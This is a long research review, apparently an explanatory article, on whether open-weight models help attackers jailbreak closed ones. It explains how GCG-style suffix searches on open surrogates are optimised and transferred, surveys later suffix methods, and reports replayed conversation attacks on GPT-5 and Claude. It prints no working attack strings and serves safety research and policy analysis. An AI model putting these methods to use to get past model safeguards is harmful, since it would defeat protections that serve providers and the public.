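# Does open-weight release weaken the security of closed frontier models?

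## What is the claim, and how could it be tested?

A large language model turns its input into text using billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets during training. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers, study it and modify it. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights private and offers the model only through an app or a programming interface. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven levels of access, from fully private to fully open. The important step for security is the one that gives outsiders the weights. It is irreversible because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already made, whereas it can patch a closed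 model for every user at once.

An attacker with white-box access has the model's internals and can compute gradients, which show how each small change to an input would move the output towards or away from a chosen result. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read the outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, reserves "white-box" for attackers who also know the training data. Few developers publish their training data, so a typical open-weight model gives only "gray-box" access under the NIST definition. Work on language models tends to use a looser definition that requires only weights and gradients.

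Two kinds of attack matter most for language models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse, and the attacker is the user. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model will read. For instance, a web page that an assistant is summarising may contain an instruction to forward the user's email.

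An attacker who cannot inspect the model they want to affect (the target) can develop an attack on one they can inspect (a surrogate). If the attack also works on the target, it has transferred. The idea predates chatbots. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers of image classifiers who train a substitute model, build the attack with full access to it, and then use the attack against the real system. If a model's weights are published, an attacker can use it as the surrogate instead of training one. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity* (2025) describes the language-model version, in which a malicious user prepares an exploit on an open-weight surrogate and immediately applies it to a closed system. The paper adds that transfer is inconsistent and hard to predict.

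### The claim, and a different worry

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) wrote that "open-sourcing one model can expose the vulnerabilities of others" in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper led from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They used "open-sourcing" to mean publishing at least a model's architecture and weights. Their evidence was a 2023 experiment in which attacks built on two open models also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

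Taken literally, this is a weak claim. The word "can" makes it true if even one attack transfers, and the 2023 experiment produced several. Deciding whether to publish weights requires knowing how often attacks transfer, to which models, and whether the attacker could have succeeded without open weights. Bengio and colleagues write more cautiously that malicious actors may be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in *similar* closed models. That wording implies a prediction that transfer should decline as the two models become less alike.

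A different worry, which Seger and colleagues discuss at greater length, is that people will misuse the open model itself. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its safety filters or fine-tune it (train it further) for harmful work. This misuse doesn't involve the closed model, so testing for it requires different evidence. For example, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. It still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and they concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little new harm. Because they tested what gpt-oss itself could do if misused, their results don't show how useful it would be for attacking GPT-5.

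A model too weak to be dangerous could still be a good surrogate. But if an open model already does what an attacker wants, the attacker has little reason to jailbreak a closed one. Attacks on closed models therefore matter mainly when the closed model is more capable than any open model, or when it has something the attacker cannot download, such as access to another person's files. Prompt injection usually falls into the second category.

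### Three routes from open weights to a closed model

The most discussed route is to optimise an attack on a surrogate model and then send the finished attack to the target. Gradients speed up the search but aren't required. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) ran an automated search against the larger gpt-oss model using only its text replies, with up to 100 attempts for each harmful request and a score after every attempt. It then replayed 40 of the resulting attacks, unchanged, on closed models. Because the search ran on an open model, the closed models' developers received only the finished attacks and none of the failed attempts, which might have exposed the attacker.

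Attackers can also use open models as helpers. Automated attacks often need one model to write and revise candidate messages and another to score the replies. A closed model may refuse this work, or its provider may notice it, but an open model with its refusals trained away avoids both problems. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to write their candidates, and in their threat model the attacker can run both the writer and the judge on their own machine. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used open models in the same two roles when they tested PAIR, a method that repeatedly rewords a request in response to the target's answers. Because the helper works on the target directly, this route does not require attacks to transfer between models, and a study that found no transfer from surrogates would not rule it out.

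The remaining route is knowledge. Someone who can examine the inside of an open model may learn how its refusals work and where they fail, then use that knowledge to write a new attack on a related closed model. Seger and colleagues list greater attacker knowledge of possible exploits among their reasons for expecting openness to favour offence as models grow more capable. This route is by far the hardest of the three to measure, because the attack is written for the closed model and measuring its success rate doesn't reveal where the attacker got the idea.

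### The quantity that matters

An attack route through open-weight models may exist without adding any risk, because people already write jailbreaks by hand and automated methods can query a closed model directly, without a surrogate. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a framework for assessing marginal risk, which is the risk that open models add relative to closed models or existing technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, summarises the steps: the analyst states the threat, identifies the risk and defences that exist without open models, gives evidence of the added risk, assesses how hard that added risk is to defend against, and states the assumptions.

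For attacks on a closed model, the core of this is a subtraction:

marginal effect = success against the closed model with open weights available − success with the best alternative

The attacks with and without open weights have to be the same in every other respect: the requests, the judge, the number of queries to the closed model, and the attacker's skill, money and time. If an attacker succeeds on 40% of requests with open weights and would have succeeded on 35% without them, the marginal effect of open weights is five percentage points.

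The available figures seldom allow this subtraction. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues report that 70% of their replayed attacks worked on GPT-5, and they cite another team that attacked GPT-5 directly and reached a success rate of at least 90%. The two studies used different set-ups, so the gap between their results is little evidence that the surrogate added nothing. A surrogate can also help by reducing the number of queries an attacker sends to the closed model, mainly because fewer queries are less likely to be noticed. An attacker who needs one query instead of a hundred benefits even if the final success rate is the same.

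"The best alternative" is also ambiguous. If the question is what open weights in general have done to closed models, the alternative is a world with no open-weight models. If a developer is deciding on one more release, the alternative is a world where attackers already have every earlier open model, so the marginal effect will usually be smaller. Bengio and colleagues warn that each release may look acceptable on its own while the total risk rises substantially.

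A clean test would give two equally skilled teams the same closed model, requests and query limit, let only one team use open-weight models, and compare their success rates. Studies more often report a transfer rate, which bears only on the success of the team with open-weight models and needs careful interpretation.

### How to read an attack success rate

A transfer rate is an attack success rate measured on a model that was not used to develop the attack. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when two such rates can sensibly be compared. They start by noting that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the usual figure is the share of harmful *requests* for which an attack worked, not the share of attacks that worked. A researcher can raise this figure just by changing what counts as success on a request.

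The success rate of transferred attacks needs to be compared with the rate at which the closed model answers the same requests without an attack, because an attack has achieved nothing if the model would have answered anyway. Some models answer some supposedly harmful requests without an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined 160 requests from an earlier study, in which models had complied with between 31% and 52% of them without a jailbreak. Many of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, one judge counted the open model Vicuna-7B's answers as harmful for 24% of requests made without an attack, and Llama 2's for none.

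An attack's measured success rate depends on how many tries it is allowed. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an attack with a 1% chance of working on each independent attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts (1 − 0.99^90), even though the attack itself is no better. Measured differences can also be large. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports results for two transferable white-box attacks on the closed model Claude Sonnet 4. One succeeded 11.93% of the time on a single try and 44.00% at the maximum number of queries, while the other rose only from 1.67% to 2.00%. The prompt injection rates that Bengio and colleagues chart count success within ten attempts, so they are not comparable with single-try rates.

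Repeating a plain request can rival a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 each plain request up to 50 times, at a setting that makes replies more random, and succeeded at least once on 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had an 88% success rate on the same model, though that study used a different judge.

The choice of judge, the person or program that decides whether a reply counts as a success, can affect the results more than anything else. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate requests into languages rare in training data. The success rate was 96.0% when the judge only checked that replies contained no stock refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model graded them for specific and convincing content. The researchers read 50 of the replies from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. *Restricting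 the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports a similar gap for Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model. Attacks on it had a technical success rate of 40%, but none produced usable harmful content. For GPT-4o, the corresponding figures were 60.9% and 45.8%.

Using one judge throughout does not fully solve this, which is a problem for transfer studies because they compare results across models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge classifies about 80% of the replies from each correctly. On one system, the judge recognizes 90% of real successes but also counts 30% of failures as successes, so it reports a 60% success rate. On the other, it recognizes 76% of real successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, so it reports 46%, a 14-point gap caused entirely by the judge's errors.

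A reported transfer rate depends on which attacks the study counted. Suppose an attack works on the surrogate for 80 of 100 harmful requests, and the researchers try only those 80 on a closed model, where half succeed. They can fairly report "50% transfer", but the attacker has got answers to only 40% of the original requests. The 50% figure leaves out the 20 requests that failed on the surrogate, some of which might have worked on the closed model. If the researchers had tried them and five had worked, the overall rate would have been 45%.

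| Invented example, out of 100 requests | Requests |
|---|---|
| Attack works on the surrogate | 80 |
| The same attack also works on the closed model | 40 |
| Closed model complies with no attack | 10 |
| Best alternative without open weights works | 35 |
| Marginal effect of open weights | 5 |

The 70% success rate that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues report for GPT-5 reflects this kind of selection. Their search covered 50 requests, but they replayed only the 40 attacks that had received the top harm score on the surrogate. Of those 40, 28 worked on GPT-5, which is 70% of the replayed attacks but at most 56% of the requests. An attack counted as working if the reply scored four or five on a scale from zero to five, where four means nearly complete instructions. Only seven attacks produced a reply that scored five on GPT-5, which is at most 14% of the requests.

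## How does an attack built on an open model come to work on a closed one?

Before the summer of 2023, people found most jailbreaks by hand. They invented a role or a story, tried it on a chatbot, and revised it when it failed. Researchers had tried to automate the search, with little success. Methods that easily fooled image classifiers worked poorly on text, largely because text can change only by whole tokens (words or word fragments), while an image can change by tiny amounts.

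In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues ran an automated search on open models to build short strings of text. They added the strings to harmful requests and sent the results to ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Several of these closed models often complied, even though the search had not used them. This surprised the researchers, according to The New York Times' *Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots* (2023). Seger and colleagues based their warning about open models on this experiment.

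### An agreeable opening as the goal

The attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix of about 20 tokens that mostly looks like nonsense. Searching for a good suffix automatically requires a numerical score that shows whether one candidate is better than another.

Zou and colleagues scored each suffix by how likely it made the model to begin its reply by agreeing and restating the request. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, so once a reply has begun with agreement, the most likely continuation is usually the answer and not a refusal. The opening has to restate the request because rewarding a single agreeable word could favour suffixes that change the subject. Zou and colleagues chose not to score suffixes by the probability of one particular harmful answer because a request has many acceptable answers, and a suffix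 tuned to one of them would be of little use for other requests.

Write x for the request, s for the suffix and y for the agreeable opening, which has H tokens. The probability of the opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what precedes it:

p(y | x, s) = p(y₁ | x, s) × p(y₂ | x, s, y₁) × … × p(y_H | x, s, y₁, …, y_H₋₁)

The search tries to minimise the loss, which is the negative logarithm of this probability:

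L(x, s) = −log p(y | x, s)

The loss is about 6.9 if the opening has one chance in a thousand, and about 0.7 if it has one chance in two.

The loss only approximates what the attacker wants, because it would be just as low if the model opened agreeably and then refused or wrote something harmless.

### Why the search needs an open model

A model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, so a 20-token suffix has hundreds of thousands of possible single-token changes. Running the model on all of them at every step would take far too long. Instead, a single gradient calculation estimates how much each change would raise or lower the loss. These estimates are rough because replacing a whole token is a large change. Zou and colleagues' method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), therefore uses them only to shortlist changes. It then measures the real loss for a sample of the shortlist,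 keeps the best change and repeats the process.

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, because the calculation works backwards through every layer. An attacker with black-box access usually can't measure the loss directly either, because that requires the probability of a specific opening to a response, which the model may never have produced. An attacker can easily do both on an open model.

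Gradients may matter less than they seem to. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) compared GCG with a simple gradient-free search, with the same computing budget for both. The simple search succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama 2 and GCG on 45%, a difference within the margin of error. This suggests that much of an open model's value to an attacker comes from cheap, private and unlimited scoring of candidate attacks. A developer could not prevent that scoring by withholding gradients alone.

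GCG worked well when Zou and colleagues attacked the model they had searched on. They built a separate suffix for each of 100 requests and succeeded on 99 against Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot with seven billion weights, and on 56 against the similarly sized Llama 2 chat model.

### Why adding up losses helps a suffix generalise

A search that uses one request and one model can exploit any accident of that pair. To find suffixes of wider use, Zou and colleagues added up the losses over 25 requests and as many as four models:

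total loss(s) = Σ over models m, Σ over requests j, of −log p_m(y_j | x_j, s)

Suppose two models each start with a loss of 5. One change to the suffix lowers the loss to 2 on the first model but raises it to 9 on the second. Another change lowers it to 4 on both. A search on the first model alone would choose the first change, but a joint search would choose the second, because it reduces the total loss from 10 to 8 while the first increases it to 11. Over many steps, the joint search filters out changes that rely on one model's peculiarities. The changes it keeps are more likely to depend on something the models have in common, which a model outside the search may also have.

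On Llama 2, a single suffix built on 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 new ones. Suffixes tailored to individual requests had worked on only 56%, although the two sets of requests were not the same. Building the suffix on many requests at once apparently helped the search avoid dead ends, as well as making the result more general.

There is less evidence that using several models helps, and the models used were not very different. Gradients from different models can be added directly only if the models split text into tokens in the same way. The four models were two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco, all fine-tuned from Meta's original LLaMA. The optimization did not reward a suffix for working on a model of another design, so its success on GPT-4 or Claude was a by-product.

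### What transferred in 2023

For the transfer test, Zou and colleagues built two suffixes on the two Vicuna models and a third on all four models, then joined the three to make a fourth. They tried these suffixes on 388 harmful requests they had not used in the search. As baselines, they sent each request alone and with a plain instruction to begin the reply agreeably.

| Closed model | Request alone | With plain instruction | Better of two Vicuna suffixes | Four-model suffix | Any of the four suffixes |
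|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 13.1% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

People usually cite the figures in the last column. A request counts as a success there if any of the four suffixes worked, so each request had up to four tries. Attacks on PaLM-2 had even more chances, because the researchers checked eight replies for each suffix and counted a success if any was harmful. Even so, the improvement over the baselines is large. On GPT-4, the four suffixes together raised the success rate 34 percentage points above the plain instruction's, and on GPT-3.5 they raised it 81 points.

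The paper's success rates differ from section to section. The text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, the table gives 86.6% and 46.9%, and the introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two models. These differences don't change the overall picture, but the attack worked on most requests to GPT-4 according to the text and on fewer than half according to the table.

Adding the Guanaco models to the search raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% and lowered it on GPT-4 from 34.5% to 29.1%. Each condition used only one or two suffixes, so either change could be largely due to chance. Joining the suffixes into one long suffix also had mixed effects, with a success rate of 79.6% on GPT-3.5 but only 24.2% on GPT-4, which often failed to interpret the input and returned a request for clarification.

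Claude 2 was the clear exception, and there are at least two possible reasons. The model may have been harder to attack, or a separate filter may have stopped the requests before they reached it. Zou and colleagues noticed signs of such a filter in Claude's chat interface. An attack on a closed model has to get past the whole system around it, and the attacker can't use a surrogate to test whether it will. Zou and colleagues also suggested that success rates were high on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs.

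One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked. This makes the attack look more dangerous in practice, but it also makes it harder to tell how much of the success came from the open models and how much from the researcher's skill at rephrasing.

The suffixes worked nearly every time on the open model Pythia-12B, but so did simply telling the model to begin its answer agreeably. A high success rate on a model this easy to attack isn't evidence that the suffixes transfer.

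### Overfitting to the surrogate

Zou and colleagues found that making a suffix work better on the surrogate models made it work better on closed models only up to a point. During the first half of their four-model search, the loss fell steeply and the success rate on closed models rose. In the second half, the loss fell only slightly and the success rate on closed models declined.

Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting. A model trained too long on the same examples starts to learn their accidental details and does worse on new ones. Here the suffix is what is being trained, and the surrogates are the examples. Early changes to the suffix probably exploit weaknesses that many models share. Once the search has used those up, it can only lower the loss further by exploiting features of Vicuna and Guanaco that GPT-4 lacks.

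*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* reports a similar trade-off in suffix length. Longer suffixes did best on Llama 2, the model used for the search, while shorter ones transferred better to GPT-3.5 and Gemini. A longer suffix gives the search more options, including ones that rely on one model's quirks.

Because an attack can overfit to the surrogate, the loss on the surrogate doesn't show when transfer has peaked. The attacker has to test candidate attacks on another model, and can do so without risk on other open models if they resemble the target closely enough. Otherwise the attacker has to query the target itself, which gives up some of the secrecy that made the surrogate attractive.

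In 2023, Zou and colleagues chose the suffix with the lowest loss after 500 steps, by which time transfer in the four-model search was past its peak. A better stopping rule might have produced higher rates than they reported.

### The 2024 retest

Many readers concluded from the 2023 results that a suffix built on one model would generally work on others. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested this on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (since retitled). Using the original method, they built three suffixes on each of three sets of surrogate models: Vicuna-7B alone, the two Vicuna models, and those two plus two Guanaco models.

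Meade and colleagues used stricter scoring. The 2023 method they had code for looked for stock refusal phrases, which is a lenient test. They instead used Llama-Guard, a language model trained to classify replies as harmful or harmless. They also subtracted the success rate without any suffix, set negative results to zero, and averaged over the three suffixes instead of taking the best. Their requests were more varied too, since 25 of the instructions in the original benchmark contained the word "bomb". Their test was easier on the attack in one respect, because they measured transfer on the same 25 requests they had used to build the suffixes, whereas Zou and colleagues had used new ones.

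Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat, and those built only on Vicuna worked to some extent on Guanaco-7B. But the average net success rate was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama 2 7B and Starling-7B-β.

The developers of those three models all used preference optimisation, which means training a model on judgments of which of two answers is better. Six of the 13 models had this training. They came from three families, and suffixes transferred poorly to all three. The other seven models had learned to refuse, if at all, by imitating example replies. Most of them were easier to attack, though OpenChat-3.5 also resisted.

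To test whether imitation was the weakness, Meade and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 on replies from Llama 2's own chat model. The new model refused almost as reliably as the original, giving harmful answers to an average of only 0.2% of plain requests across five sets of requests. But a suffix search still got it to comply with harmful requests within a few steps. How reliably a model refuses plain requests is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to an optimised suffix.

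It is less certain that preference optimisation itself provided the protection. The six resistant models came from only three families, and their developers may also have done more or better safety training. GPT-3.5 also had preference training but was the easiest closed model to attack in 2023, so such training can't be enough on its own.

Meade and colleagues also used the resistant models as surrogates, building suffixes on each of the six and on three pairs. None of these nine set-ups produced suffixes that transferred consistently to other models. Suffixes failed to transfer even between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which come from the same developer and had very similar training.

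Failure to transfer from the smaller Llama 2 to the larger is better evidence against transfer than failure in the other direction, though it rests on just three suffixes. Suffixes built on the larger model barely worked even on that model, with an average net success rate of 4%, so their failure on the smaller one mostly shows that the search had produced poor attacks. The smaller model was easier to attack directly. When Meade and colleagues repeated part of the 2023 experiment with the original refusal-phrase test, suffixes built on the smaller model worked on about half the requests they were built for.

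### How both papers can be right

Meade and colleagues wrote that their results did not contradict the earlier ones, although the papers' titles seem to, one calling the attacks universal and the other denying it. They reproduced several of the earlier results. Using the original test for success, they found that suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5. They saw little transfer to GPT-4.

GPT-4 may have changed between the two studies. Zou and colleagues had told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their findings before publishing, and expected their published examples to stop working. Meade and colleagues said they focused on open models partly because closed ones might have received unannounced fixes, while nobody could have altered the open ones between the studies. Their weak result on GPT-4 might mean that the original transfer was fragile, that OpenAI had responded to it, or both.

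Most of the remaining disagreement comes from what each team counted. Zou and colleagues tested whether at least one of a few suffixes would work, while Meade and colleagues tested how well suffixes did on average. Meade and colleagues did not deny that transferable suffixes exist, but they called the search unreliable because most runs produced no good suffix, and transfer inconsistent because suffixes from a given set of surrogates failed on most other models.

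In ten runs of the search, nine might produce useless suffixes and one might produce a suffix that works on half of all requests to the target. Either the average success rate of 5% or the best rate of 50% would then correctly describe the experiment.

Real runs do vary this much. Meade and colleagues, replicating the attack on Llama 2 7B, built three suffixes and tested them on new requests. The best succeeded on 59.7% and the average was 38.0%, compared with the 84% that Zou and colleagues had reported for a single suffix. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) examines more than a thousand suffixes, each built for a single request to the open model Gemma 2. Most worked on more than 2% of the harmful requests tested, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

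A patient attacker can discard the failures, so the best suffix matters more than the average one. But a good suffix can be hard to find. Meade and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours of computing for each search, which they considered beyond an average attacker's means, and many of their searches on well-defended models still failed. An attacker must also identify the best suffix, which may again require queries to the target. The average still matters because it indicates how much work this will take.

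### What distinguishes the suffixes that transfer

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for properties that predicted which suffixes would work on requests or models other than those used to build them. They built 10,000 suffixes on each of four small open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests.

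Their measurements use a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Earlier research had found that the difference between harmful and harmless requests corresponds roughly to one direction among these numbers. To find it, one averages the activations for many harmful requests and subtracts the average for many harmless ones:

refusal direction v = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

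Adding v to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model more willing to answer harmful ones. For a request with activation a, and activation a′ once the suffix has been added, Ball and colleagues defined the suffix's push as the distance it moves the request away from refusal:

push = (a · v) − (a′ · v)

Suffixes that pushed activations further from the refusal direction transferred more often. Requests whose activations lay less along that direction before the suffix was added were also easier to jailbreak. Movement in other directions had a smaller effect, which varied by model. Similarity in meaning between the original and new requests accounted for less than 5% of the variation in success. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on others.

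A strong general-purpose suffix seems to weaken refusal itself, largely regardless of the request. This explains fairly well how a suffix built on 25 requests can work on hundreds more, but it only partly explains transfer between models. Each model has its own refusal direction, and it isn't obvious why a string that pushes Vicuna away from refusal should do the same to GPT-4, unless the two models are similar in some relevant way. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, because measuring the suffix's effect along GPT-4's refusal direction requires the model's weights.

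Ball and colleagues also found that attacks can transfer better in one direction than the other between two models. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2, the more resistant of the two, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than suffixes built on Qwen did on Llama. A plausible explanation is that a suffix strong enough to overcome firm refusals can also overcome weak ones.

If the pattern holds generally, suffixes from an easily broken surrogate will tend to work only on easily broken targets, which is a problem for attackers whose closed target is better defended than the open models they can download. A harder surrogate might produce stronger suffixes, but Meade and colleagues found that searches on such models often produce nothing useful. An open model with robust refusals could conceivably be the more valuable surrogate for someone with enough computing power to break it, but the evidence for that conclusion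 comes from only two small models.

### Later suffix methods

Since 2023 researchers have worked on the two main shortcomings of GCG. A reply that opens agreeably may not go on to give a harmful answer, and each search yields only one suffix, whose quality is unpredictable.

*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addressed the first problem. Its loss still rewards an agreeable opening, but also penalises refusals that come after it. Once the opening appears reliably, the loss penalises continuations that look compliant but contain nothing harmful. The paper also changed how the search selects tokens, so it needs fewer steps. On three open models attacked directly, the method succeeded on every request. GCG succeeded on 54% of requests on Llama 2, the hardest of the three.

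To test transfer, Xu and colleagues built one suffix on Vicuna-7B and tried it on four closed models. It succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 30% for GCG. It succeeded on 8% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, 6% to Gemini 1.5 Flash and 4% to Gemini 2 Flash, compared with 0%, 4% and 0% respectively for GCG. The tested requests included the 25 used to build the suffix, so these figures are, if anything, too high. But the researchers confirmed successes by hand after an automatic check, so the judging was stricter than in 2023.

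A better search nearly tripled transfer to GPT-3.5 but made little difference elsewhere. Poor optimisation was probably not the main obstacle, since a method that succeeds every time on open models should then have done much better on GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini. One possible explanation is overfitting, because a more powerful search on a single surrogate can fit that surrogate more closely. Another is that the newer closed models lack the weaknesses that Vicuna and GPT-3.5 share.

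Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) addressed the second shortcoming in *SALSA*. They collected 1,686 suffixes that GCG had produced on small Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and trained a small generative model to write new ones in the same style. The model produces 100 suffixes in about 0.04 seconds, whereas a GCG search on Llama 2 13B took about six minutes per request. An attacker can therefore try a hundred quick guesses instead of one carefully optimised suffix.

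Rajput and Subramanyam's suffix generator, SALSA, succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% of requests to GPT-4o, counting a request as a success if any of the 100 suffixes worked. With the same number of tries, an earlier generator, AmpleGCG-Plus, reached 98% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on GPT-4o. Its GPT-4o result rose to 22% when its training suffixes also came from Vicuna and Guanaco. Rajput and Subramanyam attribute SALSA's advantage to training on suffixes from three model families. That fits the reasoning behind summing losses over several models, but the two generators also differ in other ways, and about three quarters of SALSA's training suffixes came from one model.

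SALSA's success depends heavily on how many suffixes it tries. On Llama 2 13B, which was not among the source models, it succeeded on 96% of requests with 100 suffixes and on 5% with one. If each suffix had an independent 5% chance, 25 suffixes would succeed on 72% of requests and 100 on 99%. The measured rates were 73% and 96%, so the individual suffixes are weak and the high success rate comes mostly from repetition. On GPT-4o, SALSA succeeded on 45% of requests with 100 suffixes. The same arithmetic gives each suffix a chance of roughly 0.6%, although a few easy requests could make the true average higher.

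Sending the same request repeatedly can also work without suffixes, as Chouldechova and colleagues found with Llama 2. SALSA's table of results for closed models compares it only with the other suffix generator, so it doesn't show how much the suffixes add on GPT-4o. Measuring that would require sending each plain request 100 times as well. An attack that sends 100 messages for every request also loses much of the benefit of being prepared in private.

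TAO-Attack and SALSA both appeared in 2026, but the closed models they tested were already old. GPT-3.5, on which every suffix method does best, dates from 2022, and GPT-4o from 2024. Their developers had since released several newer generations with different safety training and filters. High transfer rates to GPT-3.5 show that attacks built on open models can work on closed ones and that researchers have become better at making them transfer, but they are a poor guide to the risk to a current model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that GCG suffixes built on a small Qwen model for prompt injection succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but about a fifth to a third of the time on other Qwen models.

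## How often do text attacks transfer to recent closed models?

Optimised suffixes succeed much less often against newer closed models. One white-box attack in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* succeeded on 88% of single tries against GPT-3.5 and 11% against GPT-4o. Most attacks that researchers transferred to closed models in 2025 and 2026 use ordinary language instead. They reframe a harmful request or spread it over a conversation, so a filter that looks for garbled text is unlikely to catch them.

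Reported success rates for these newer attacks range from under 5% to 98%, partly because the studies differ in tries, selection and judging.

### Forty attacks replayed on five closed models

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues replayed the 40 top-scoring attacks from their search on gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model. The search used 50 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests that researchers use to compare attacks. Each attack is an invented conversation that includes replies the model never gave and ends with the harmful request. An attacker can send the whole conversation as one input through a programming interface.

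The researchers also sent the attacks to four closed models besides GPT-5. A score of four or five again counts as a success, and a zero is a refusal.

| Closed model | Scored 0 | Scored 4 or 5 | 95% interval | Scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 36 (90%) | 77–96% | 11 (27.5%) |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 28 (70%) | 55–82% | 7 (17.5%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 28 (70%) | 55–82% | 9 (22.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 7 (17.5%) | 9–32% | 3 (7.5%) |
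| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 6 (15%) | 7–29% | 2 (5%) |

These are Wilson intervals calculated from the counts, and they account only for chance in which attacks the search produced. Although they are wide, the gap between 28 successes on GPT-5 and seven on Claude Opus 4.7 is too large to be due to chance. At the top score, the difference between seven and three successes could easily be due to chance. The averages at that score are more convincing evidence of a difference, with 22.5% for the three OpenAI and Google models and 6.2% for the two Claude models.

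The published scores for GPT-5 add up to 39 replies, not 40. This hardly matters, since 28 of 39 is 72%.

The source of the 40 attacks is a larger puzzle. The paper reports that the search reached the top score on 72% of the 50 requests, which is only 36. Either some requests supplied more than one attack, or the two figures come from different runs. If several attacks share a request, they are likely to succeed or fail together, and the intervals understate the uncertainty.

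The choice of judge is a more serious weakness, because gpt-oss-120b was both the surrogate and the judge. The search kept conversations whose replies this judge scored highly. If the judge overrates a certain kind of reply, the search will have favoured conversations that produce it. Those conversations may well produce the same kind of reply on GPT-5, which the judge would then overrate too. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues left checks by people or other judges to future work. Judge error is less likely to explain the gap between providers, because the judge would have to score similar replies from Claude and GPT-5 very differently, and most of Claude's replies were plain refusals.

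### Would the closed models have answered anyway?

In the paper's tests, gpt-oss-120b complied with none of the original HarmBench requests when they were sent on their own. It complied with 48% when sent only the last message of each finished attack, in which the search had already reworded the request. The full conversation raised the rate to 90%. Counting only responses with the top score, the rate was 12% for the last message alone and 74% for the full conversation.

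On the surrogate, the invented conversation accounts for much of the attack's success, especially for the most harmful replies, but the rewording also contributes a lot. The researchers did not run either comparison on the closed models, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 needed the invented conversation or would often have answered the reworded request alone. In both cases, the attacker would have prepared the successful text on an open model.

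*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also used HarmBench and found that GPT-5 complied with none of the original requests when they were sent without an attack. The study used a different judge and accessed the model differently, but its result makes it unlikely that ordinary compliance accounts for much of the 70%.

The score without an attack isn't always close to zero. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of attacks hidden in images, GPT-5 scored 26% with the attack and 24% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 20% with the attack and 30% without it.

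### A lower rate on GPT-5

Lian and colleagues tested an attack that, unlike GCG, searches only text that reads fairly naturally and accepts any reply with the same harmful meaning. They used the weakly defended Vicuna-7B to guide the search.

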